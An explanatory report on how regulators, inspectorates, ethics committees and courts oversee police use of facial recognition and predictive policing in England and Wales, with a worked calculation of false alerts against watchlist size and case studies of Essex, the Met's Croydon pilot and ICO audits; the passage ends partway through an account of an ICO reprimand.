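# Independent oversight of AI used by police and security services

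## The tools, the overseers and what counts as constraint

Police forces and security services use artificial intelligence to match faces, forecast crime and rank people by the risk they seem to pose. Independent oversight means that an institution outside the police or security service checks this use. Privacy regulators, police inspectorates, city councils, courts and parliamentary committees have all done this in at least one country. They act at different times and see different amounts of what the police do, and only some can order the police to stop.

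What an overseer can usefully control depends on how the tools work, so the tools come first.

### How facial recognition works

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, facial recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database. It gives each pair a similarity score, which measures only how alike the two faces are. Somebody has to set the match threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also misses some true ones.

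Retrospective facial recognition searches a database after the event for faces similar to a stored image of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera or a clip from a phone. British forces mostly search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, is replacing the database's search algorithm after tests found bias in it. The system returns a list of the most similar faces. An operator checks the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

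Live facial recognition uses cameras, usually on a marked van, to scan the faces of passers-by and compare each one immediately with a watchlist of images of wanted, missing or otherwise listed people. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes a third type, operator-initiated recognition, in which an officer photographs one person with a phone app to identify them.

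Under the procedure that Essex Police (2026) issued in April, when a live system produces an alert, an operator compares the two pictures by eye and tells an officer on the street only if the match looks right. The officer approaches the person, confirms their identity from documents or with a fingerprint device, and then decides what to do. An alert alone should not ordinarily be grounds for arrest, and the officer is free to ignore it. Many alerts lead to no action even when the match is correct. According to the Metropolitan Police's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's first four deployments of the year scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them known to be false. Fifteen alerts ended in arrest and fourteen in no action.

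Live facial recognition is now routine in England and Wales. POST counted 13 of the 43 police forces using it in March 2026, and by June Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, listed 14 in *England* (2026). The Home Office has promised 40 vans beyond the first 10, enough for at least one per force. The Metropolitan Police alone scanned more than three million faces in a single year, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, and says the technology has led to more than 2,100 arrests in total. Results vary a good deal. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that railway police in London spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests.

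Retrospective searches get less attention than live deployments but happen far more often. Police ran 291,341 of them in the year to 31 March 2026, up from 252,798 in calendar 2024. The newer figure comes from HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of the inspection by the face-comparison vendor CaraComp. Of those searches, 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't measure how often the match was the right person, because a search of millions of images will usually turn up somebody who looks similar.

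### How predictive policing works

Predictive policing is software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. Place-based systems divide a map into small cells, often about 150 metres across, and use the recorded times and locations of past offences to score each cell for the coming shift. Commanders send patrols to the highest-scoring cells. A weakness of this method is that the data include only offences that police found or people reported. More patrols in a cell can therefore lead to more recorded crime there, which raises its next score.

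Person-based systems use a model that learns from past cases which features went together with an outcome, such as being arrested or becoming a victim, and then ranks everyone on file by how closely they fit the pattern. Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police built such models from a database covering more than 90% of the city's population, according to *Police use of AI*, written by Cardoso (2026) for the campaign group Liberty. The data included mental health records, housing status, teenage pregnancies and free school meals, and the models gave risk scores to children as well as adults.

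Predictive tools are harder to count than camera vans. The closest recent figure Cardoso gives comes from the Probable Futures project, which mapped more than 70 police AI tools of all kinds in England and Wales.

For an overseer, the main difference between the two families of tools is how quickly errors show. An officer can check a face match against a driving licence in minutes. A risk score concerns something that has not happened, and the police response may change whether it does. An undeserved high score may therefore go unnoticed by everyone, including the person scored.

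### A worked example: 100,000 passers-by

Live facial recognition has one setting that matters a great deal and that people can check without technical skill. Its effect can be quantified using *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Essex Police uses Corsight's software.

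The laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 recruited people, who had walked past the cameras nearly 4,000 times between them. Testers ran the video through the software once with these people's photographs on the watchlist, to count how often the system found them, and once without, to count how often it mistook them for somebody else. Each run also used about 180,000 police custody images of other people.

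At a match threshold of 55, which some operational deployments have used, the system correctly identified 89.3% of listed people (the true positive identification rate) and set off alerts for 0.17% of unlisted people (the false positive identification rate).

No force uses a watchlist of 180,000 images, so the laboratory scaled the false alert rate down for shorter lists. If each comparison with a stranger's picture has a tiny chance *p* of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* pictures does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is approximately *N* × *p* when that product is small. A list one tenth as long therefore gives about one tenth as many false alerts, or about 1 in 5,700 faces for a list of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The true positive rate barely changes, because a listed person still has to match only their own picture.

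If 100,000 people walk past and 20 of them are on the watchlist, the system finds 20 × 0.893, or about 18 of them. With the long list, the other 99,980 people set off 99,980 ÷ 5,700 false alerts, which is also about 18. With the short list, they set off about 2. So for the same software and the same crowd, half of all alerts are wrong with the long list and about one in ten with the short list. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds in the laboratory's results.

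| Match threshold | Listed people found, of 20 | False alerts, 18,000 images | False alerts, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 19 | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 18 | 53 | 5 |
| 55 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 60 | 17 | 5 | under 1 |
| 63 | 17 | under 5 | under 1 |

These figures are less certain than they look. The false positive rate at threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts involving three people, and its standard error is nearly as large as the rate. Street use suggests a lower rate. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's claim that 353,000 faces have been scanned since the spring without a false match. A rate of 1 in 57,000 would have produced about six. Either Essex used a higher threshold or an even shorter watchlist, or the few false alerts in the laboratory test overstate the false positive rate.

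The true positive rate may err in the other direction. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes how University of Cambridge researchers, commissioned by Essex Police, sent 188 actors past live cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system found only 50.7% of those on the list at the same threshold of 55. The laboratory test was easier for the software because its watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken on the same day the volunteers walked past. That probably explains some of the gap, but it is unclear whether it explains all of it. At the Cambridge rate, the system would find ten of the twenty listed people, and with the long list most alerts would be false.

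The point about watchlist length still holds, and length also affects fairness. At threshold 50, the laboratory found that false alerts fell most often on Black women. With 18,000 images on the list, the expected false alert rate for Black women passed 1 in 1,000, the limit that national police guidance suggests, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable. With 1,800 images at the same threshold, the rate dropped well below the limit and the laboratory judged the system equitable.

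Real watchlists differ in this way. The Metropolitan Police used between 16,834 and 16,846 images at each of its first four deployments of 2026, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, which looks much more like one list for the whole city than four local ones. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records 9,233 images on the list for the city centre on 12 December 2025 and 2,734 on the list for Pendleton Precinct the next day. Essex Police explains the technology to the public by comparing it to an officer on a high street with a dossier of 1,000 faces, but the Metropolitan Police's lists had nearly seventeen times as many.

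An overseer can therefore set a rule on watchlist size. Forces already log the number, and checking it does not require access to the vendor's code. A threshold is harder to regulate from outside because products use different scales, so 55 on Corsight's scale cannot be compared with the 0.64 in London's log.

The rule can remove wanted people from the list. The sum above assumes that all twenty stay on the shorter list, but if police cut a list tenfold at random, only about two would remain. A limit works when it leads officers to keep the people they have some reason to expect at that location, and existing rules barely do this. Essex requires reasonable grounds to suspect that "one or more persons" on the watchlist will attend the location, a test that a list of any length can pass.

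### What makes an overseer independent

An overseer can be independent of the police in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to consider appointment, budget, access to information and the right to publish separately.

The most visible aspect of an oversight body's independence is who appoints its head, for how long, and who can dismiss them. The Home Secretary appoints the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, so the office is outside the police but still open to influence from the department that pays for their facial recognition vans.

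An oversight body's funding determines how much of its legal power it can use. A regulator with powers of inspection but no engineers, for example, will be able to inspect only paperwork. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's November 2026 plans for a new watchdog but asked whether it would have enough resources and specialist expertise for its responsibilities.

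Access to information covers logs, watchlists, test results and the software itself. The Metropolitan Police ran fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months and announced one false alert among almost half a million faces. Statewatch asked for more details under freedom of information law, and the force said they would appear in an annual report, due around October 2026. The announced figure may well be right, but the force released it during a national debate about new law, before publishing the full evaluation. An overseer with a legal right to the records could have checked the figure without waiting for the report.

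The right to publish matters because private advice is easy to ignore. Under the Police Act 1996, the chief inspector of constabulary reports every year to the Home Secretary, and HMICFRS publishes the report as *State of Policing*. A committee that reports only to a chief constable may give equally good advice, but nobody outside will know whether the force followed it.

Independent testing is different from independent oversight, though police statements sometimes treat them as the same. The National Physical Laboratory is a serious scientific body, but police science offices commissioned its Corsight evaluation, which covered only the algorithm's performance. It was not the laboratory's job to decide whether Essex should scan a shopping street at all.

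### When overseers act, and with what power

Prior approval means that police must get an outside body's permission before they buy or use a tool. After-the-event review is an audit, inspection or investigation after use has begun. Refusing a tool is easier before a force has signed contracts and trained its officers, but at that stage the approving body can assess only promises about the tool. Later reviewers can examine how the tool has been used, but by then the force has come to rely on it.

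The other distinction is between advice, which police may decline, and binding power, which lets a body order police to change or stop a practice. The watchdog that the UK government plans would fall between the two. It would advise, scrutinise and monitor compliance, and according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), its enforcement action could "in extreme cases" end in a court injunction against a force, which a judge would decide whether to grant.

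Internal sign-off can be mistaken for prior approval. In Essex, a superintendent normally authorises each live deployment in writing and a chief officer can veto it, but both work for the force. The elected police and fire commissioner, who is independent of the force, must be told beforehand but cannot block the deployment.

Six models of oversight combine these features differently:

- Police self-governance with outside advice leaves the decision to the force, which consults ethics committees, academics or testers and publishes its own rules.
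- Data protection authorities, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforce privacy law on police as they do on other organisations, mainly through audits, investigations and orders.
- Specialist inspectorates and commissioners examine policing or biometrics in particular, and usually recommend more than they can command. HMICFRS inspects all 43 forces in England and Wales, as Hancock (2026), in *HMICFRS updates and overview of publications*, explains.
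- Surveillance ordinances, a US form of local law, make police disclose surveillance technology and usually obtain elected officials' approval before they use it.
- Courts and statutes set legal limits on a tool, or forbid it, and judges enforce those limits when somebody brings a case.
- Intelligence oversight bodies supervise security services, whose secrecy rules out much of the publicity that the other models depend on.

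### What counts as constraint

Having an overseer is one thing and being held back by it is another. Constraint here means a change in what police actually do with a tool that can be traced to an oversight body, a court or a law. A new policy document that leaves deployments as they were does not count. The changes that do count fall on a scale of four steps:

1. Disclosure: police reveal a tool, or facts about its use, that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.
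2. Changed practice: police go on using the tool under tighter limits, such as a shorter watchlist, a higher threshold or fewer permitted purposes.
3. Pause: police stop using the tool for a time, with a return in view.
4. Permanent end or refusal: police abandon the tool, or never get it because an outside body said no.

The scale ranks how far use has been cut back, not the value of each step. A lasting tenfold cut in every watchlist would protect more people from wrongful stops than a month's pause. Disclosure is the weakest step, but without the published logs from London and Manchester, nobody outside those forces could compare their watchlists.

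Two tests decide how much credit an overseer deserves. The first is who caused the change. Police drop tools for many reasons unrelated to oversight, including cost, poor results, a vendor's withdrawal and bad press. If the railway police in London give up live facial recognition after spending £320,000 for no arrests, that could happen without any overseer acting. In Bristol, police and council shut down two of their risk-scoring models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate, and Cardoso's account mentions no outside body that ordered it. Dates are often the best evidence, because an overseer cannot have caused a change that came before it acted. Press reports can get the order wrong. Biometric Update tied Essex Police's pause in live deployments to an ICO audit, but the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) puts the pause before the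 audit.

The second test is whether use resumed after the pause. Essex's cameras were back on the street in April 2026. A pause counts as a delay if use resumes unchanged, and as changed practice if use resumes under new limits that appear in both the policy and the deployment records.

Even a change that passes both tests can make a model of oversight look more effective than it is, because strict rules may be easiest to adopt where police wanted the tool least. A city that bans live facial recognition before its police have asked for it gives up little, but its ban will look completely successful. In the UK, Police Scotland and the Police Service of Northern Ireland both use only retrospective facial recognition, although Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner and Northern Ireland is still considering what oversight to set up. The commissioner may therefore not be the reason Police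 Scotland doesn't use live recognition. Perhaps neither force wanted it much.

The bias also makes some good overseers look ineffective, because those who face the most enthusiastic forces will have the least to show for their work. The most informative cases are those in which police were already using a tool, wanted to keep it, and stopped or cut back after an outsider intervened.

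## The case for police self-governance with outside advice

Police in England and Wales have largely governed their own use of facial recognition, within general laws on privacy, equality and human rights. They have taken outside advice but have not been bound to follow it.

### The commissioner's argument

Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, made the case for this approach in June 2026 in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology*. He argued that criminals adopt new tools at once while Parliament takes years, so a force that waits for a new law before each new use of technology will always be behind. He did not ask for the police to be exempt from the law. The Human Rights Act, data protection law and the Investigatory Powers Act already bind the Met, and by his count at least five regulators and commissioners oversee it. He objected to passing a new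 statute for every tool, saying, "We cannot legislate for every incremental development in technology."

He is right that the law has been slow. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the Met first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, and the Home Office opened its consultation on rules for the technology in December 2025. A force that had waited for Parliament would have waited more than nine years. But during that time police scanned crowds under detailed rules they mostly wrote themselves. Liberty (2026) replied to the speech by asking why the Met was expanding before strong legislation existed. The best police answer is that general law applied throughout, and that a court has found the Met's policy compatible with human rights.

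A second argument is that police chiefs have to answer for failures and face the victims' families, while a regulator who blocked a data tool would not. Rowley pointed to the official reviews that follow domestic killings and the deaths of children, which he said always conclude that agencies failed to connect information they already held.

The third argument is that forces have the data to test the tools. In October 2024, Essex Police officers in Southend stopped somebody whom the cameras had wrongly matched to the watchlist. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports that the force then ran the day's footage again with the same watchlist and a match threshold of 40 instead of 55. The system flagged nine people instead of five, and the extra four looked like people on the list, though the images were not conclusive. The higher threshold, which was supposed to protect the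 public, had probably let four wanted or missing people walk past. Only the force could have run this check, because nobody else had the footage, which it normally deletes within 31 days.

Rowley also claimed that alerts from live facial recognition are nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest as a conventional stop and search, and that about 80% of Londoners support the technology. The arrest comparison is skewed in favour of facial recognition, because an alert concerns somebody police are already looking for, while a search usually begins with suspicion of a stranger. The claim about public support may well be true, but people can support the technology without wanting the police to be its main supervisor.

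Self-governance usually comes with published rules. Essex Police requires the authorising officer to explain in writing why each deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to record the watchlist's composition, the threshold and the outcome. The policy generally keeps victims and witnesses off watchlists. Publishing the rules gives outsiders a standard to hold the force to, although the force can rewrite them whenever it likes, and the April 2026 text is the fourth version.

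The government wants to do more of this work nationally. In January 2026 the Home Office announced a National Centre for AI in Policing, or Police.AI, to build, test and assure AI models, along with £115 million over three years to identify, test and scale new tools. The plan includes a public register of police AI. A complete register would improve disclosure, because outsiders such as the Probable Futures researchers currently have to piece together which tools forces use. Central testing would also spare each of the 43 forces from having to judge vendors' claims itself. But Police.AI would be testing tools it had built or had a budget to spread, so somebody else would still need to check its tests.

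### What the Croydon pilot can establish

The Metropolitan Police's main recent evidence comes from Croydon, where it fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that officers used the cameras in 24 operations and made 173 arrests, including 37 for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%.

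The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras find wanted people. One of the people arrested was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Some of the others would have been arrested without the cameras, but nobody knows how many.

The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. A before-and-after comparison can show that crime fell but not why, because it cannot separate the effect of the cameras from everything else that changed between the two winters. Neighbourhood officers were on the street during every operation and may have had an effect of their own. The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime tends to fall anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. The Met also chose Croydon because earlier deployments there had gone well, so facial recognition may have been used in the comparison year too.

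Researchers usually estimate the cameras' effect by measuring the change in crime in a similar town centre without them over the same months, then subtracting it from Croydon's. If crime in that comparison area had fallen by 8%, only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall could be attributed to the cameras. The Met announced its percentages without a comparison area or the number of offences behind them.

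The Spectator Australia attributed the fall to deterrence, on the well-supported principle that people offend less when they expect to be caught. That is possible, but one arrest every 35 minutes works out at about 100 hours of camera use in six months, or more than 4,300 hours, so deterrence would have had to last through all the hours when the cameras were off. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group opposed to the technology, the researchers who studied Essex found no noticeable effect on crime. Both results could be right, because Essex used vans and Croydon used fixed cameras.

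None of this delayed the expansion. On 23 June 2026 the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cited the Croydon arrests in support of cameras in the West End, and the next day Rowley announced that fixed cameras would become mainstream in central London. Rowley said the Met runs small pilots to see "what works and what does not", but he announced this expansion before the force had published its full evaluation.

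### Why Essex paused

Essex is the best evidence for the model, because there a force paid for research, received an awkward answer and stopped using the tool.

Essex Police began regular deployments of facial recognition in August 2024. Jennings records that over the following year the system scanned about 2.6 million faces in 76 deployments, with 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. In the Cambridge test with 188 actors in February 2025, the system missed about half of the people on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black people significantly more often than people from other groups. If 100 Black and 100 White people on a watchlist walked past, it would identify about ten more of the Black people.

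Whether this is unfair depends on whose position one takes. Essex Police stresses that the national worry has been about innocent people being stopped, which a higher rate of correct matches does not cause. But two equally wanted people would face different chances of arrest depending on their race. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Liberty Investigates that this "warrants further investigation".

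The study also gave some reason to worry about false matches. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance. If errors had been equally likely for everyone, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six errors are too few to be more than a warning sign. Yet Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's public summary, states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

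The results of the Cambridge test and the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same software are closer than they look, although the two are usually contrasted and the laboratory found a much larger share of listed people. At the threshold Essex uses, the laboratory's test found 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men, a gap of almost eight points in the same direction as Cambridge's. The laboratory reported that differences across its six groups of ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them, but they may still be real. The gap between Black and White men alone is about three times its standard error, though picking out the highest and lowest of six groups afterwards exaggerates the difference. Part of the gap may also come from the test conditions, because more of the Black participants walked past on the day when the system worked best.

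Essex Police has given two accounts of what caused the pause. In its public summary, the force says it paused after receiving the Cambridge study. In its impact assessment, it records three false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025 and says it paused on 26 August because of them, but it also lists the pause among its responses to the Cambridge study. Both accounts could be true. The force received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one, and its ethics committee was already discussing both sets of results on 20 November, so the Cambridge findings had probably arrived by late August. Most likely, the force already had the unfavourable Cambridge findings when the false alerts occurred, and the third alert prompted the pause.

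Big Brother Watch sees the pause as vindication. In 2025 it obtained the force's earlier impact assessment and criticised it for relying on tests of other companies' software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that Essex Police denied that this criticism led to the pause and attributed the pause to early findings. No outside body ordered the force to stop, so self-governance deserves credit for the pause.

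The pause was long, at about seven months, but it changed practice only modestly. By the summer of 2026 the force had carried out 22 further deployments and made 57 arrests, and Essex Police now shares a policy with Kent that extends the system to the neighbouring county. The software now rejects small watchlist pictures and compares a passer-by's face only once it reaches 60 pixels, up from 50. The supplier also says it has reduced the racial disparity, but the force's summary gives no other evidence for this. The threshold is still 55. The watchlists for the 16 deployments that Essex Police listed in June had between 1,872 and 2,645 images, compared with an average of about 2,000 before the pause.

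### What ethics committees see

Essex also has a data ethics committee, run by ecda, the county's public-sector data partnership. The committee first considered live facial recognition in July 2023, before the force had bought a system, and was broadly supportive. It advised the force to be clear about its intended uses and open with the public, and the force responded with detailed policies and an engagement plan.

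ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) show that at the committee's most difficult meeting, held during the pause, members advised the force not to ignore either study, to bring the Cambridge and laboratory researchers together to work out why their results differed, to test the algorithm regularly and to train every officer at a deployment. Essex Police says it adopted these recommendations. It now reviews the outcomes of alerts every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, which is useful, but its published account mentions no joint meeting of the two research teams. Instead, the force asked Professor Paul Taylor, the police's national Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. The Cambridge researchers had suggested that the threshold could safely be lowered. Taylor advised against going below 50 or above 55, and thought that the 1.7% gain in identifications from dropping to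 51 might not justify the extra false alerts. The force left the threshold unchanged.

Members can advise only on what they are told. At the November meeting, the force told them that poor-quality watchlist images were the main reason for the false alerts and that the software now rejected such images. That explanation fits two of the four cases well. But Jennings describes the third picture as being of reasonable quality, and the fourth, a side view of a missing child, was more than twice the recommended file size. The system gave the fourth match a score of 75, so none of the thresholds the force was considering would have prevented it. The minutes record questions and answers but no inspection of logs or images by the members.

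Other committees have the same weakness. West Midlands Police and its elected commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019 that reviews the force's data projects and publishes its minutes, but the chief constable still makes the decisions. In London, the London Policing Ethics Panel examined the Met's live facial recognition trials in 2018. According to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), the panel's interim report raised concerns about misidentification, the making of watchlists and the risk that limited trials would lead to "unlimited adoption". The Met has since expanded its use of the technology, as the last warning suggested it might, moving from trials to vans, then to fixed cameras in Croydon, and from there to the West End.

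The Met has also rejected outside advice openly. It commissioned University of Essex researchers to observe six of its early trials, and they found that only eight of 42 matches were correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that they urged the force to stop testing and that the Met attacked their findings. The Met in 2019 and Essex Police in 2025 had the same arrangement with their researchers but chose to react differently.

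### Police marking their own homework

Critics say that self-governance lets police judge their own work, and that is close to what happened in Essex. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, the officer who authorises deployments, also wrote the equality impact assessment and helped to present the project to the ethics committee. Even honest people tend to read ambiguous results favourably when they run the project. One example is the claim on the force's public page that poor images caused all four false alerts. The same page also contains a mistake that makes the force look worse. It gives the number of faces scanned as "more than 108,000", but the figure in the assessment is nearly 2.6 million, and the smaller number makes the false alert rate look 24 times as high.

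The other problem is delay. Essex Police scanned crowds for six months before the Cambridge test and continued for another six months before pausing. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit that mentioned it.

Defenders can reply that Essex Police commissioned the research, published it in full and turned the cameras off within days of a run of errors. The regulator's auditors arrived in November, almost three months later. An outside body with the power to order a stop might have acted later than Essex did, or not at all. The force has also invited Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who wrote the critical 2019 report on the Met, to review its programme, though in February 2026 the date of Fussey's assessment had not been agreed.

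This is a good reply, but it leaves out why Essex tested the software. The force says that national police guidance and case law framed the decision, and that it was meeting its legal duty to consider how its practices affect different groups. Without that duty, and a court ruling that had enforced it against another force, Essex might never have commissioned the Cambridge study.

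## The case for data protection authorities

Data protection law puts its own duties on a force like Essex, and a permanent regulator enforces them. In the UK that regulator is the ICO. Every EU country has at least one equivalent, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU agencies, including the police agency Europol.

### Why supporters want to build on them

The ICO argued for its own role in February 2026, when it answered the Home Office's consultation on new rules for police biometrics. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* states that data protection law applies to any technology that processes personal information. The law therefore covers a camera van, a phone app or a risk score from the day a force starts using it. This answers Rowley's complaint that Parliament cannot pass a statute for every new tool,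 because a law written in general terms does not require one.

Supporters also point to the ICO's independence. The Crown appoints its head on ministers' advice and can dismiss them only if both Houses of Parliament ask. Most of the money for its data protection work comes from a fee that organisations pay for handling personal data, so it depends less on the Home Office than the biometrics commissioner does.

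Unlike a police inspectorate, the regulator can also take enforcement action against software companies that handle personal data. In 2022 the ICO issued an enforcement notice against Clearview AI, an American company that had copied billions of face images from the internet and sold searches of them to customers including police forces.

Ministers also have a good diplomatic reason to leave the ICO's powers alone, whether or not the ICO uses them well. Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK because the EU judges British data protection adequate. The ICO warned that a law reducing its oversight of the police could lead the EU to reverse that judgment, which would damage the exchange of data between British and European police forces.

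### How the legal tools work

The EU adopted the Law Enforcement Directive in 2016 to govern how police handle personal data. The UK wrote the directive's rules into Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU.

The first rule is that police may process a face template used to identify somebody only when that is "strictly necessary" for a law enforcement purpose, because both laws treat such data as sensitive. Hunton's *UK ICO Considers Application of Data Protection Law to Live Facial Recognition* (2025), a law firm's summary of ICO guidance, says the force must tie the processing to a specific purpose, demonstrate that nothing less intrusive would achieve it, and show how the processing will be effective. A force that wanted to scan a high street for twenty wanted burglars would have to explain why visiting their last known addresses would not be enough.

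The force must also write a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk processing begins, describing the processing, the risks to people and the safeguards. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for retrospective searches runs to about 30 pages and covers the purpose, the handling of the data, the effects on privacy, the legal position and people's rights. The force writes and signs off the document itself, but courts can enforce the duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its assessment was deficient, according to GDPR Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police* (2020).

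If the assessment shows a high risk that the force cannot reduce, the force must consult the authority before it starts. The authority then has six weeks, or about ten with an extension, to give written advice, and it can use its other powers at the same time. This prior consultation is the closest that data protection law comes to prior approval. But the force itself judges the remaining risk, so it can skip consultation if it believes its safeguards are sufficient. The directive lets countries address this by empowering their authorities to list types of processing that always require consultation.

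Once a tool is in use, the authority can audit it. In the UK, section 129 of the 2018 Act allows an audit with the force's consent and section 146 allows the ICO to compel one. An audit produces recommendations, so to bind a force the ICO must issue an enforcement notice, which orders the force to take or refrain from certain steps. The force can appeal to a tribunal.

Some data protection authorities can also fine police forces, up to £17.5 million in the UK. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive leaves penalties to each country, and some countries exempt the state from fines. French law, for example, does not let the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, fine the state for its own data processing.

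On paper, a data protection authority can stop police from using a tool, either before they start or after years of use. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has had these powers over facial recognition since 2018.

### The ICO's early advice

The ICO spent 17 months investigating the live trials by South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police. As Computer Weekly reported in 2019, it then urged forces to slow down and asked the government for a binding statutory code, because forces were working inconsistently without one. It set out its view of the law in a formal Opinion, which the 2018 Act lets it publish but which does not compel anyone to act.

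Three months later the Met announced that it was moving from trials to operational use. The Court of Appeal later found the faults in the South Wales assessment, in a case where the ICO was only an intervener, a third party that gives the court its view. The government did not promise legislation until November 2026, seven years after the ICO had asked for a code.

This was a weak result for a long investigation. The ICO's defenders can say that the law was unsettled, since the High Court had ruled in favour of South Wales Police a few weeks before the Opinion appeared. An enforcement notice issued then would probably have gone straight to a tribunal and might well have failed there.

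### The audits of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the ICO began auditing forces one at a time, starting with South Wales and neighbouring Gwent, which both agreed to take part. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected a selection of records and watched demonstrations. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave the forces the top rating, "high" assurance, for both live and retrospective use.

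The ICO's auditors made 17 recommendations, six on live and eleven on retrospective facial recognition. Two were high priority and none was urgent, the level the ICO reserves for clear and immediate risks to a force's ability to comply with the law. The auditors mainly wanted accurate records of how long the forces keep data, regular policy reviews, and proper version numbers on documents. South Wales Police could show that it had obtained its watchlist images lawfully, and it told the public clearly about deployments. Five years after the Court of Appeal faulted the force's impact assessment, the auditors listed its assessment procedure among its strengths. Litigation and regulation probably both contributed to the improvement.

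The public saw only a summary. Computer Weekly noted that it gave each recommendation's priority and the type of facial recognition it concerned, but no specifics. Someone then requested the full report, and the ICO's log entry for the request, *IC-418086-K1W9* (2025), lists the outcome as "Information withheld". South Wales Police had meanwhile welcomed the audit as independent assurance. Outsiders could not check how far the praise was deserved, and the summary includes a warning against comparing it with audits of other forces.

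The ICO went on to audit Leicestershire Police, which had been trying out retrospective recognition since 2015 and did not use live cameras. It found a "reasonable" level of assurance, one grade below South Wales. According to Biometric Update, the ICO recommended better technical training for the force's data protection staff. The ICO also audited Essex Police, during that force's pause. The ICO's *West Yorkshire Police* (2026) records another audit, published in June, and its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) listed Greater Manchester as next.

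In August 2026 the ICO summarised the results. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* that it had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part. South Wales and Gwent received only 17 of these, so the other forces averaged more than twenty each. The ICO had started with one of the most experienced users in the country and found more to correct at the forces it examined later.

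The faults were also more serious than missing version numbers. Some forces lacked clear senior responsibility for the technology, or had staff who did not understand their own roles. Some needed to make sure they took images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and did not keep them too long. Forces also needed to do more to check accuracy and reduce bias. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, quotes the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, as saying that "significant improvements are still needed". Compliance was better for live than for retrospective recognition, which fits how forces use them. A live deployment has a written authorisation and a van with signs on it, while officers run hundreds of thousands of retrospective searches a year out of public view.

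The ICO audited the Metropolitan Police, the largest user of live facial recognition, last. It had postponed the audit at the force's request while the force defended a legal challenge to its policy on the technology. The ICO published the results in November 2026, with 29 recommendations, three of them urgent. The Met had begun announcing fixed cameras for central London five months earlier.

The audits produced some disclosure and, if the forces keep their word, will lead to better records, training and testing. They did not stop any deployment, and could not have, because a force may reject an audit recommendation. The published totals also do not show what forces agreed to when they "partly accepted" a recommendation. A force that agreed to review its watchlist policy but declined to shorten its watchlists might fall into this category.

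### When the ICO gave an order

The ICO can be tougher. In October 2026 it issued the Met a reprimand (a formal criticism) and an enforcement notice over a platform called Auror. Retailers use Auror to share information about shoplifting, and one of its modules uses image matching to link incidents to individuals. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Met staff used it between March 2023 and September 2024 without formal approval. They opened about 500 accounts, 375 of them active. In the last nine months of that period, they uploaded personal information about 179 people, including three children.

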